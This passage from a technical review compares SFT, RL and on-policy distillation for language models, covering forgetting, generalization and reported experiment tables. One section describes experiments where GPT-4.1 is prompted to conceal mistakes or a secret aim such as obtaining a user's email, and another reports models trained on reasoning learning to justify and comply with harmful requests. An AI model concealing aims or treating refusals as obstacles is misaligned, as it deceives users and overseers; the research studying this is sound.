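They use bell curves on a number line to show when this expectation fails. The target has a large hump at −3, representing old knowledge, and a smaller one at 3.5, representing the new task. A model with a single hump near −3 can reach the new one only by stretching or moving. By the time it covers 90 per cent more of the new hump, its overlap with the old one has fallen by 64 points under forward KL and 70 under reverse KL, so forward KL, the SFT-like method, forgets slightly less.

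If the model starts with two humps, at −3.5 and 0.5, the order changes and reverse KL forgets less. Forward KL trains the model on samples from the new hump at 3.5. The model first stretches its smaller hump towards them, then takes probability away from its larger hump, and its overlap with old knowledge falls by 12 points. With reverse KL, which trains on the model's own samples, the smaller hump moves from 0.5 to 3.5 and the larger one stays nearly where it was. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model resembles the two-hump case because it already has many separate ways of behaving. When they put the new hump further away, reverse KL began to cause forgetting too.

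The example shows that reverse KL can preserve old behaviour. Most of the samples in the reverse KL run come from the old hump, so the model keeps training on its old behaviour. But when a language model is trained on Countdown with RL, all the prompts are Countdown problems, and it gets no training on chat or safety questions. The example therefore doesn't explain why the model's answers to those questions stay the same.

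Chen and colleagues also question Shenfeld and colleagues' rule that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. RL models had both the smallest divergences and the least forgetting, but across all their models and tasks the correlation between the two was only 0.52, and it did not hold within SFT. Training the smallest Llama model on general knowledge with its own stored answers produced a smaller divergence than training it with the larger model's answers (39 against 48) but more forgetting (a loss of 34.6 points against 28.9).

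Some of this disagreement comes from comparing divergences across different tasks. Divergence depends on the task and the length of its answers, so it runs into the hundreds on Countdown but not on general knowledge. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 0.9 points after GRPO on Countdown, with a divergence of 35, and 14.0 points after SFT on its own general-knowledge answers, with a divergence of 3. Shenfeld and colleagues proposed the rule for models that learn the same task, where it has more support. Even there, they cannot explain how a change on the new task disrupts old abilities.

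### Who writes the prefix and who writes the next token

When a model trains on its own samples, it supplies both the prefixes and the tokens that follow them. The experiments so far can't show which of these protects old abilities. Nie (2026) argues in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* that researchers have paid too little attention to the prefixes, which Nie calls states.

| Method | Who writes the prefixes | What the model learns from |
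|---|---|---|
| SFT | The demonstrator | The demonstrator's tokens |
| RL | The model | A reward |
| On-policy distillation | The model | A teacher's predictions or continuations |
| DAgger | The learner | An expert's actions |

On this view, exposure bias and forgetting have the same cause. SFT trains the model on prefixes it might never generate, without controlling how that training changes its behavior on the prefixes it does generate. On-policy methods instead train the model on prefixes it generates itself.

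Nie tested this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small model, on school maths (GSM8K). SFT with extreme settings damaged it, and the damaged model served as the teacher for a student model. The student generated the start of each answer, the teacher continued it for a short stretch, and the student learned to predict the continuation.

| Model | School maths | Truthfulness | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
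| Original | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| Extreme SFT (the teacher) | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Student of that teacher | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% |
| RL | 47.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% |

The student beat its only teacher on all three tests. According to Nie, a teacher can still make good next-token predictions even if its own full answers go wrong, and a student that generates the prefixes itself can learn from those predictions without being led into the teacher's mistakes. On a measure based on word use, the student's outputs were as far from the original model's as the teacher's were, yet the student forgot much less, which is another case where distance alone doesn't predict forgetting.

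A student could also do better than a damaged teacher by learning less from it. That would explain why the student's general-knowledge score is close to the original model's. It would not explain why the student beats the original in maths, but that gain is only 1.8 points. The maths scores all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 500, which suggests the gain is nine questions.

Two of Nie's other results limit the claim. Mild SFT raised maths scores more than RL did and barely lowered performance elsewhere, so training on prefixes the model didn't write need not cause forgetting. And when the teacher supplied only its probabilities for the next token, the student's maths score fell to 4.0 per cent, even though the student still wrote every prefix. In the version that worked, only the first token of each continuation follows a prefix written entirely by the student, and later tokens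 follow prefixes that also contain the teacher's tokens. Nie's experiment supports the idea that prefixes matter, but it doesn't show that they matter more than the tokens the model learns to write after them.

### The claim that SFT memorizes and RL generalizes

A model can keep all its old abilities and still learn a new task too narrowly. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) started the debate about this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, which used two tasks: GeneralPoints, a card game in which the player combines four cards by arithmetic to make 24, and V-IRL, a navigation task with street scenes. They trained models under one set of rules and tested them under another. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but could count as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL improved performance under both the old and new rules, while SFT models did well only under the rules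 they had trained on.

The title of Chu and colleagues' paper oversimplifies the contrast between SFT and RL, because RL began from a model that SFT had already trained. They found that SFT had to come first because it made the model's output format stable enough for RL to work. Their experiment therefore compares further SFT with RL after SFT, and these also differ in whether the model wrote the text it was trained on.

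In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) traced much of the failure to training prompts that never change. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. After training on Sokoban with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", a Qwen model solved 98 per cent of ordinary puzzles but none in which the prompt asked for the moves as numbers. When the researchers kept the prompt with numbers but scored the old words as correct, the model solved 93 per cent, so it could still plan its moves but was ignoring the instruction. The instruction had been identical in every demonstration, so reading it could not have lowered the loss.

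They made two changes to the demonstrations. To vary the prompts, they gave the moves random names in each example and changed the values of the face cards. To add written reasoning, they put worked solutions before the answers. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates.

| Training | Sokoban as trained | Moves as numbers | Larger grid, two boxes | Cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
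| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 6% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 7% |
| SFT, written reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 86% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 98% | 40% | 89% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% | 80% |

Varied prompts taught the model to read the instruction, but did not help with harder puzzles or card values above 10. Written reasoning helped with those. With both varied prompts and written reasoning, SFT did better than RL on every test in the table. For a Llama model, however, RL still did better on one of the harder tests, hands of five cards, with 37 per cent against 23 for SFT.

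The comparison favours SFT in some ways. RL was a weak baseline in places, since the Llama model solved only 43 per cent of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL training. The researchers also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests. Most importantly, the written reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained with RL on the same two games. SFT can evidently pass on a skill that generalizes, but RL had helped to create the skill in this case.

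### Longer training and better demonstrations

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, studied a more realistic case. They trained pre-trained models on about 20,000 maths problems with long solutions written by Qwen3-32B, then tested them on programming, science and other subjects. After one pass through the data, the models showed large gains in maths and small gains or losses elsewhere, as earlier studies had reported. The researchers then kept training for eight passes. Performance on several of the other subjects fell at first, then recovered and ended above its starting level.

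The falls coincided with very long answers that went from one unproductive idea to another. As training continued, the answers became shorter and more accurate. For the same number of updates, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave a score of 59.9 per cent on hard science questions, while one pass over 20,000 examples gave 46.8 per cent. Researchers who stop training after one pass can therefore mistake unfinished learning for a failure to generalize.

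The choice of demonstrations mattered as much as the length of training. The table shows Qwen3-14B-Base after eight passes over different datasets of about the same size.

| Demonstrations | Competition maths | Programming | Hard science | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Maths, with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same, with the reasoning removed | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
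| Short solutions by people | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

All this training was off-policy, yet it changed free generation on subjects that the demonstrations never covered. Training on reasoning about a simple number game improved programming, which suggests that the model had learned general habits such as checking a result and abandoning a bad approach. The smallest model in the study, with 1.7 billion weights, gained little or nothing from the same data and kept writing very long answers.

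Ren and colleagues attribute the poor results of training on human solutions to their quality, since many skip steps. Some of the harm may also come from unfamiliar text, because solutions by Qwen3-32B are probably closer than human ones to what a smaller Qwen3 model would write.

Training on the long reasoning transferred broadly, but it also made models comply with harmful requests much more often. Models trained without the reasoning changed far less. Before any training, 6 per cent of answers to harmful requests contained a self-justification such as "for educational purposes". This rose to 31 per cent after training without the reasoning and 67 per cent after training with it. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to treat a refusal as another obstacle to work around.

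They also compared SFT with GRPO on the same problems, with the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, but results on general abilities were mixed. They don't conclude that SFT is better, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO depends heavily on reward design.

### Equal numbers of samples

RL usually trains on more text than SFT does. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), RL on maths problems sampled eight answers to each prompt, whereas a typical SFT dataset contains one. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on five maths benchmarks from 42.7 to 50.9, and on twelve other reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem matched RL in maths but scored lower on the other tasks.

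Hou and colleagues then enlarged the SFT dataset in stages:

- With one correct answer for each of the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved during RL, SFT did a little better on the other tasks than it had with all the problems.
- With as many correct answers as RL had used, about 39,000, it came close to RL.
- With as many answers of any kind as RL had used, about 138,000, it equalled RL. About 98,000 of these had wrong final answers, and SFT imitated them as if they were right.

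The researchers suggest that wrong answers still contain useful steps. They also labelled the methods in each solution and found that larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. Models trained on those datasets used the rare methods more often on other subjects. This fits the researchers' view that SFT needs many samples because rare methods seldom appear in a small dataset. But the larger datasets also contained more of everything else, so rare methods may not be the reason SFT needs many samples.

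The source of the demonstrations also mattered. With one answer per problem, SFT generalized better from answers by the RL-trained version of the same model than from answers by Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. A mixture with 70 per cent of its answers from the RL-trained version did better than either source alone. With 138,000 answers, the best mixture had 90 per cent from the RL-trained version and did better than RL.

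Some of RL's lead in the smaller comparison may reflect the format of the answers. After SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions, the model scored 1.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score around 10 per cent. The RL-trained model scored 45.7 per cent. A score so far below chance suggests that the marking software often could not read the SFT model's answers, and such failures lower an average that is meant to measure reasoning.

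These studies show that the SFT loss doesn't limit a model to memorizing, but they leave open whether a developer can skip RL, because the best demonstrations in both Lin and colleagues' and Hou and colleagues' experiments came from RL-trained models. To produce such demonstrations, a model has to try many solutions and find out which ones work. SFT can then pass on most of the benefit.

### An honesty experiment that favours someone else's mistakes

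Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested GPT-4.1 in 2026 and reported on LessWrong that it learned to admit mistakes better from mistakes it had not made than from its own, which suggests that a model's own text is not always the better training data. In their method, self-report fine-tuning, each demonstration contains a factual question and an answer, then a question about whether the answer was true, and then an honest reply. Half of the answers are wrong, and the honest reply to those admits the mistake.

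The researchers sampled ten answers to each question from GPT-4.1 and chose questions that it got right 40 to 80 per cent of the time. They then made two versions of a dataset in which the model confesses to a wrong answer. The version they call on-policy uses wrong answers that the model gave in the samples, and the off-policy version uses wrong answers that it never gave. These terms describe only the wrong answers. The questions and the wording of the confessions are the same in both versions, so the experiment doesn't compare confessions that the model wrote with confessions that someone else wrote.

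The researchers tested the models in situations unlike those in training. In one test, a system prompt told the model to argue for an answer and conceal any mistake in it, and the researchers then asked whether the answer was true. The model trained on answers it never gave confessed to a mistake 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was correct. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, about the same as with no training. In another test, the model acted as a tutor with a secret aim, such as getting the user's email address. When asked directly, the model trained on answers it never gave nearly always admitted the aim, while the model trained on its own mistakes did so much less often.

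That model also became less reliable. It gave wrong answers to 48 per cent of new factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 could answer, compared with 11 per cent for the model trained on its own mistakes. The original model got 9 per cent wrong, although the post's summary describes its error rate as essentially zero. Chaurasia and colleagues attribute the errors to the first half of the demonstrations, which teaches the model to give false answers. They conclude that developers could use the method to question a model about hidden behaviour, but not to train a model for release.

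Neither of the two explanations tested accounted for the difference in honesty. The first was that the model believes its own mistakes, so training it to confess to them teaches it to deny what it thinks is true. But mistakes it made often and mistakes it made rarely gave nearly the same results. The second was that the model trained on its own mistakes had learned to disown only its own answers. But both models rejected wrong answers from other sources 89 per cent of the time.

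The two datasets may teach different things. A model that gives an answer it would never choose and then says the answer was false is practising admitting a lie, rather than the honest error it admits when it corrects its own mistake. Concealing a secret aim is more like lying than making a mistake. This explanation is only a guess, and the results come from one model, mostly with a single random seed. If the guess is right, the model's ordinary samples could not have provided the missing examples, because a model that answers factual questions as well as it can makes errors but tells very few lies.

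## On-policy distillation, where a teacher scores the student's own text

A model that trains on its own text needs some way to tell which parts of it are worth repeating. RL usually gives one reward for a whole response, which doesn't show where a long solution went wrong. On-policy distillation gets a score for every token from a second model, called the teacher, which is usually larger or better trained. The model in training is the student. One update has four steps:

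1. The student receives a prompt and samples a response.
2. The teacher processes the prompt and the response in a single pass, without generating anything. This gives the teacher's probability for each of the student's tokens, given the student's own prefix.
3. Each token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The student then samples new responses for the next update.

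With $\pi_\theta$ for the student and $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right].$$

The average of each term over the student's samples is the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher at that prefix. Most implementations treat the prefixes as fixed when they compute the update, so each token's update depends only on its own score.

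The question about the Danube shows how this works. Suppose the student has written "In the", and only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.46 |
| North | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |
| Caspian | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.92 |

The average score, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.84, so the reverse KL is 0.84. If the student samples "North", the update makes that token much less likely. The student then writes "Sea", which scores +0.02 because the student gives it a probability of 0.95 and the teacher gives it 0.97. The penalty therefore falls on "North", where the answer went wrong, and not on "Sea", which follows naturally from it. Thinking Machines give a real example in which the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The tokens that began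 a wrong line of reasoning received the largest penalties, and the wrong final answer received none.

On-policy distillation provides a training signal at every token, like SFT, and uses the model's own prefixes, like RL. As in DAgger, an expert gives feedback on the situations the learner gets into. But a DAgger expert names the right action, whereas the teacher here scores only the token the student chose. A student that samples "North" learns to avoid it without learning that "Black" was the best alternative. Some versions compare the two models' probabilities for many tokens or the whole vocabulary, which provides this information but requires more computation.

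### GKD and MiniLLM

Two research groups published versions of the method in June 2023. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) proposed Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), which is explicitly based on DAgger. In GKD, the student writes an adjustable share of the training responses, and the rest come from a fixed dataset. The divergence that training reduces at each token is chosen separately, and can be forward KL, reverse KL or something in between.

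The GKD experiments used T5, an older family of models from Google, with a teacher of about 3 billion weights and students of 77 to 800 million. The students had already been through SFT, because a teacher's feedback on very poor responses is of little use. Averaged over the student sizes, on-policy GKD's gain over the starting student was 2.1 times that of the usual distillation methods in summarization, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in school maths. In summarization, it did better with 5 per cent of the articles and no human summaries than ordinary distillation did with all the articles and their summaries.

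These experiments vary the source of the training responses separately from the divergence, so they test exposure bias more directly than most. For a given divergence, training on the student's own responses generally worked better than training on fixed ones, so the gain did not require a switch from forward to reverse KL. The best divergence varied by task. Some of the gain could still come from more varied training text, since the student writes new responses throughout training, while the fixed dataset for school maths contained only about 5,300 worked solutions.

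*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) minimized the reverse KL between whole responses, so each token's score also included the scores of all later tokens. This sometimes led small students to write degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly. Mixing the teacher's probabilities into the sampling reduced this problem. The objective also favoured short responses, to the point where students gave empty ones. Averaging the later scores instead of adding them reduced this bias.

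MiniLLM trained a 7-billion-parameter student with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA teacher. GPT-4 rated the models' answers to 500 held-out instructions, and the scores here are percentages of the rating it gave the reference answers. The student scored 76.4 per cent with MiniLLM's method, compared with 73.0 per cent after SFT on human answers and 73.6 per cent after SFT on the teacher's answers. The teacher itself scored 79.0 per cent.

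Some students scored higher than their teacher on another measure, overlap with the reference answers. Gu and colleagues suggest that the teacher suffered from exposure bias because it was trained with teacher forcing, and that the students avoided it. Reverse KL could also explain the result. Gu and colleagues sampled all answers at temperature 1, where a model that spreads its probability widely produces more odd tokens, and training with reverse KL reduces this spread regardless of who wrote the prefixes. In Agarwal and colleagues' summarization tests, divergences closer to reverse KL gave better results at temperature 1, and the differences narrowed as the temperature fell.

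### Compute savings and recovered behaviour

In 2025, Kevin Lu and colleagues at Thinking Machines applied the per-token version to a reasoning model. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 maths and reasoning prompts with solutions written by a stronger model, after which it scored 60 per cent on the AIME 2024 competition. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70 per cent.

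They extrapolate from their SFT results that SFT would need about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. On that estimate, on-policy distillation used a ninth of the computation SFT would need if the teacher's solutions already exist, and a thirtieth if the teacher has to generate them. They also cite results from the Qwen team that don't depend on extrapolation. The Qwen team started with a model that scored 55.0 per cent and raised its score to 67.6 per cent with 17,920 GPU hours of RL, or to 74.4 per cent with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation.

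None of these savings account for the computation used to train the teacher. Thinking Machines showed why this matters by training Qwen3-8B-Base with RL, then using the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, whereas RL had taken 70. They attribute this to RL using most of its computation to find a good strategy, which distillation can then copy. In a further run, training the student on 5,120 of its own solutions to a single maths problem brought it close to the teacher's AIME score, so the training had clearly changed how it solved other problems too.

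The method can also restore lost behaviour without erasing new knowledge. Training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of 70 per cent company documents and 30 per cent chat lowered its instruction-following score from 85 to 79 per cent. The researchers then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on chat prompts. Instruction following rose to 83 per cent, and accuracy on questions about the documents rose from 36 to 41 per cent. The student had only six points of instruction following to recover, though, whereas the model trained only on documents had fallen to 45 per cent.

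### Why SFT on a model's own samples does harm

Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions after plain SFT on its own samples, which helps show what a teacher adds. Thinking Machines found that gradually lowering the learning rate stopped the decline but did not reverse it.

Exposure bias can't have started this decline, because every prefix was the model's own. The cause is probably, as the company suggests, that a finite batch of samples is a noisy target. Suppose the model gives "Black" a probability of 0.6 and samples it. SFT then pushes that probability towards 1. Over a very large number of samples, pushes towards other tokens would cancel this out, but in a small batch they don't. In on-policy distillation with an identical teacher, both models give "Black" 0.6, so the score is zero and nothing changes. If the student later drifts, the scores push it back towards the teacher, which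 stays fixed. This advantage comes from using the teacher's probabilities as targets, so a student trained on prefixes it didn't generate could have it too.

### An expert that takes over part-way

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for any token the student writes, but most companies that sell access to their models don't provide these probabilities. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative developed at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The paper studies agents that fix software bugs, a task that takes up to 80 turns of reading files, running commands and editing code.

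1. The student starts work on a bug.
2. At a random turn between 0 and 30, an expert model takes over. It receives the whole history, rewritten in its own format, with no indication that another model produced it.
3. The expert continues until it submits a fix. The researchers keep the run only if the fix passes the software's tests.
4. SFT trains the student on the expert's turns, with the student's turns serving only as context.

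In the blog post *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer explains why they did not use DAgger itself. A DAgger expert supplies one action at a time and never finishes the task, so there is no completed fix to test.

The larger student was a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 32 billion weights that had already trained on 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the expert. The table gives the share of real software issues resolved on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

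| Further training | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| Corrections, with SFT on the student's turns too | 31.8% |
| Corrections, without the filter for repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The second and fourth rows use the same loss, the same expert and nearly the same number of runs. They differ mainly in who wrote the prefixes, so the four-point gain is good but not conclusive evidence that an agent benefits from training on situations it gets into itself. Four points is 20 issues out of 500, and the researchers discarded runs in which the student finished before the expert took over, which may have left harder bugs in the training set. A rival model trained on about 5,000 expert runs also had a published score of 40.2 per cent, although it scored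 only 36.4 per cent when Lauffer and colleagues tested it.

The student's own turns were useful as context, but training the 32-billion-weight model on them removed almost the whole gain, even though every run had ended in a working fix. Runs written entirely by the student also made that model much worse. Training the 7-billion-weight student on its own turns made no difference. The repetition filter mattered for both sizes. It removed runs in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or issued 20 file-reading commands in a row. These made up under 4 per cent of the runs in the larger model's data, and all had passed the tests.

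Lauffer and colleagues also measured how far students drift from the expert by converting the history at each turn into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between student and expert histories rose sharply between turns 10 and 30 and kept growing, even though these students had trained on the expert's runs. However, taking a different route to a fix is not necessarily worse. The trained student resolved 32.6 per cent of issues when the expert took over between turns 16 and 30, compared with 31.0 per cent when the expert took over in the first seven turns, a difference of only eight issues.

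### Teachers on text they would not have written

When an expert or teacher continues a student's text, the prefixes are unlike its own. Wang, Yan and colleagues call this reversed exposure bias in *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026). They used Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as teachers for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and found two signs of it. The teachers gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did. The teachers' predictions on student text also moved further from their predictions on their own text as the text got longer.

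Neither result shows that the teacher's feedback is unreliable. The average gap between the two models' log probabilities on the student's text is the reverse KL, which is positive whenever the models differ, however good the teacher is. Two solutions to the same problem also diverge as they get longer, so even a perfectly reliable teacher would make increasingly different predictions about them.

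Repetitive text provides better evidence that a student's mistakes can affect the teacher's predictions. A good predictor of text will expect a loop to continue. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a student falls into a loop and the teacher also gives the repeated tokens high probability, so the student is hardly penalized. In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a teacher continued a student's text from different points. The teacher rarely repeated itself when it started from the prompt, but did so more often when it started near or after the student's first repeated paragraph. This resembles self-conditioning in chat models, which made more mistakes after a history full of mistakes.

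Thinking Machines call reverse KL "unhackable", arguing that a low divergence always means behaviour that the teacher assigns high probability to. But as the loops show, a token can be likely after a bad prefix and still be useless to the reader.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, MOTAB, limits how far the student can stray. The teacher's probability for each reasoning step must stay above a threshold, which is lower where the teacher is uncertain. If a step's probability falls below the threshold, the program goes back to just before the sharpest drop in probability, and the teacher continues from there. The demonstration then contains the student's mistake, a transition and the teacher's correction. SFT on such demonstrations improved reasoning scores by about 3 per cent on average.

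### What the per-token score leaves out

Fu and colleagues also examine a bias in the usual per-token loss. Let $r_t = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_T)$ for the token at position $t$, which is the score with its sign reversed. In a family of update rules, training lowers the log probability of that token in proportion to a weight $G_t$, or raises it if the weight is negative:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-t}\, r_T.$$

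The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later tokens count.

With $\gamma = 1$, each token is scored on itself and everything after it, which gives the true gradient of the reverse KL between whole responses. With $\gamma = 0$, as in Thinking Machines' method, each token is scored only on itself. For example, suppose a student starts a solution by listing cases, which the teacher considers just as likely as the student does, but the student always goes wrong halfway through the list. The per-token rule penalizes the tokens where it goes wrong but never the decision to list cases, even though the student might have done better with a method it can finish.

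The per-token rule is biased but much less noisy. Fu and colleagues prove an upper limit on its variance that grows with $T^2$, where $T$ is the response length, compared with $T^4$ for the unbiased rule. In a small simulated task, higher values of $\gamma$ made training noisier, and at $\gamma = 1$ the learner wandered instead of moving steadily to its target. Thinking Machines also saw no benefit from values above zero. The bias would not matter for a student that could match its teacher exactly, because every $r_t$ would then be zero under either rule.

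Much of the harm to training in Fu and colleagues' experiments came from mismatched tokens. The teacher and student may split the same text into different tokens or mark the end of a response with different special tokens, in which case the teacher gives a very low probability to a token that is correct in the student's format. With a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 student, ordinary on-policy distillation raised the average score on five maths benchmarks from 28.2 to 36.4 per cent. Ignoring the mismatched special tokens raised it to 40.7 per cent. The researchers' main proposal, which compares the two models on several of the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, reached 41.7 per cent without that correction. The teacher scored 56.0 per cent.

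### Behaviour the student almost never produces

On-policy distillation has particular trouble with behaviour that is new to the student, because of how reverse KL changes the probabilities. A model turns a raw score for each token, called a logit, into a probability. If $A(v)$ is the score of token $v$ from the worked example and $\bar A$ is the average score at that prefix, the two divergences move the logit of $v$ on average in proportion to

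$$\text{reverse KL: } \pi_\theta(v)\,\big(A(v)-\bar A\big), \qquad \text{forward KL: } \pi_T(v)-\pi_\theta(v).$$

The reverse KL update for a token is multiplied by the student's own probability of that token, so the student learns little about tokens it rarely samples, however much the teacher favours them.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ErrOPD* by teaching the teachers an error. The task was to score eight items and return a list, and about a fifth of the teachers' lists ended one item early. The students almost never made this mistake. If a student makes it with probability 0.0007, the formulas give an initial push towards the error of about 0.008 under reverse KL and 0.4 under forward KL, which is 50 times as large.

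Both methods trained on the student's own responses. After 42 updates, forward KL had raised the students' error rates by 13 to 23 percentage points, compared with less than 0.05 points for reverse KL in every model family. The researchers then enlarged the reverse KL update to match the forward KL update, but only at the point where the list could end early. With this change, the students in both model pairs they tested learned the error.

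Reverse KL gives only limited protection against a faulty teacher. When training ran for five times the original 42 updates, three of eight Qwen3 runs came to make the error as often as the teacher. Qwen3 students that already made the error in as few as 0.11 per cent of their samples reached at least half the teacher's rate within the original 42 updates. Always choosing the most likely token will never reveal a mistake that occurs a fifth of the time, so Li and colleagues recommend checking distilled models on sampled responses.

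The same factor holds back useful behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues use it to explain why some students fail to learn from much stronger teachers. In their clearest case, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and its Qwen3-8B teacher used different special tokens to end a response. Training taught the student to stop using its own end token, but the student didn't learn to use the teacher's because it gave that token almost no probability. Its responses grew longer and more repetitive even though its next-token predictions still overlapped heavily with the teacher's, which Zhang and colleagues call spurious agreement. Giving both models the same end token, or ignoring that token in training, prevented the collapse.

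A mismatch at one position can also disturb learning elsewhere, because all positions share the same weights. Updating a student on one token nearly always moved that token's probability in the direction of its score, but updating on a whole batch did so only about half the time. In one group of 200 positions, the end token accounted for 32 per cent of the influence that positions had on each other.

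SFT on solutions like the teacher's helps on-policy distillation because it makes the teacher's preferred tokens likely enough for the student to sample, but distillation may still add little. After SFT, distillation from Qwen3-8B with written reasoning turned on raised average maths accuracy from 52.9 to 58.1 per cent for a student with 8 billion parameters, from 47.0 to 50.8 per cent for one with 4 billion, and only from 20.1 to 20.9 per cent for one with 1.7 billion. The teacher scored 67.1 per cent.

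Zhang and colleagues' method switches to forward KL wherever the student gives too little probability to the teacher's high-probability tokens. It scored 1.4 to 2.5 points higher than ordinary on-policy distillation in maths and 2.9 to 3.4 points higher in programming.

### Two methods with different targets

The usual explanation for the success of on-policy distillation is that it removes exposure bias. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses this explanation to contrast it with training on a teacher's fixed text. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, point to another difference, which would remain even if errors never accumulated. They consider a student that minimizes its average divergence from several teachers. With forward KL, as in SFT, the best student is the arithmetic mean of the teachers'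 distributions. With reverse KL, as in on-policy distillation, it is their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1.

This also applies to a single teacher if the student's original version is treated as a second teacher, a simplification that Di and colleagues propose. Suppose a question has only one correct answer, and the original student gives it with probability 0.99. The table shows the result of combining the original student, at equal weight, with each of two teachers.

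| New teacher's probability for the correct answer | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no useful information) | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 0.0001 (confidently wrong) | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The geometric mean preserves much more of what the student knew with the uninformative teacher, which could help explain why on-policy methods forget less. It does far worse with the confidently wrong teacher, because multiplying by a tiny probability almost cancels the student's confidence. In practice, mismatched end tokens can produce such extreme probabilities.

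Long responses create a further difficulty, because in the geometric mean over whole responses, the probability of the next token also depends on how well the teachers agree about the text after it. Suppose two teachers would continue a correct opening in slightly different words, with distributions that overlap by 99 per cent at each token. Over 500 tokens, the overlap shrinks to 0.7 per cent. A wrong opening that both teachers would continue in the same way can then become more likely than the correct one. The per-token loss leaves out this later text, so training does not optimize exactly the same target, and the theory describes real training only approximately.

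If the two methods have different targets, a better result from on-policy distillation is not by itself evidence that exposure bias was limiting SFT. Testing that requires changing the prefixes and the objective separately. Agarwal and colleagues kept the divergence the same, Lauffer and colleagues kept the SFT loss, and both found that using the student's own prefixes helped. Li and colleagues kept the student's prefixes and changed only the direction of KL, which determined whether a rare behaviour spread within the training budget. Exposure bias probably accounts for some of the gains, but no experiment has yet measured how much.

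## Self-distillation and rewriting demonstrations in the model's own words

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that already behaves well, but many developers have only a file of demonstrations or a written instruction. Several recent methods use this fixed material but bring training closer to what the model would write itself. Some make the model its own teacher, some rewrite the demonstrations, and some reduce the weight of tokens the model assigns low probability. One objection to all of them is that training which favours what a model already tends to write may not change its behaviour.

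### A model that teaches itself from a demonstration

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that a model often does a task better when given an example. Its method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), is on-policy distillation in which the same model is both student and teacher. The student's prompt contains only the question, while the teacher's also includes a demonstration that answers it and a request for the teacher's own answer.

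The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher improves slowly during training. The theory behind the method uses reverse KL, but forward KL gave the best results.

SDFT rests on what Shenfeld and colleagues call the in-context assumption. Ideally, training would aim for the distribution closest to the current model among those that do the task well, because, as *RL's Razor* showed, a small move causes little forgetting. The assumption is that the model with a demonstration $c$ in its prompt is already close to this ideal $\pi^*$:

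$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \approx \pi^*(y \mid x).$$

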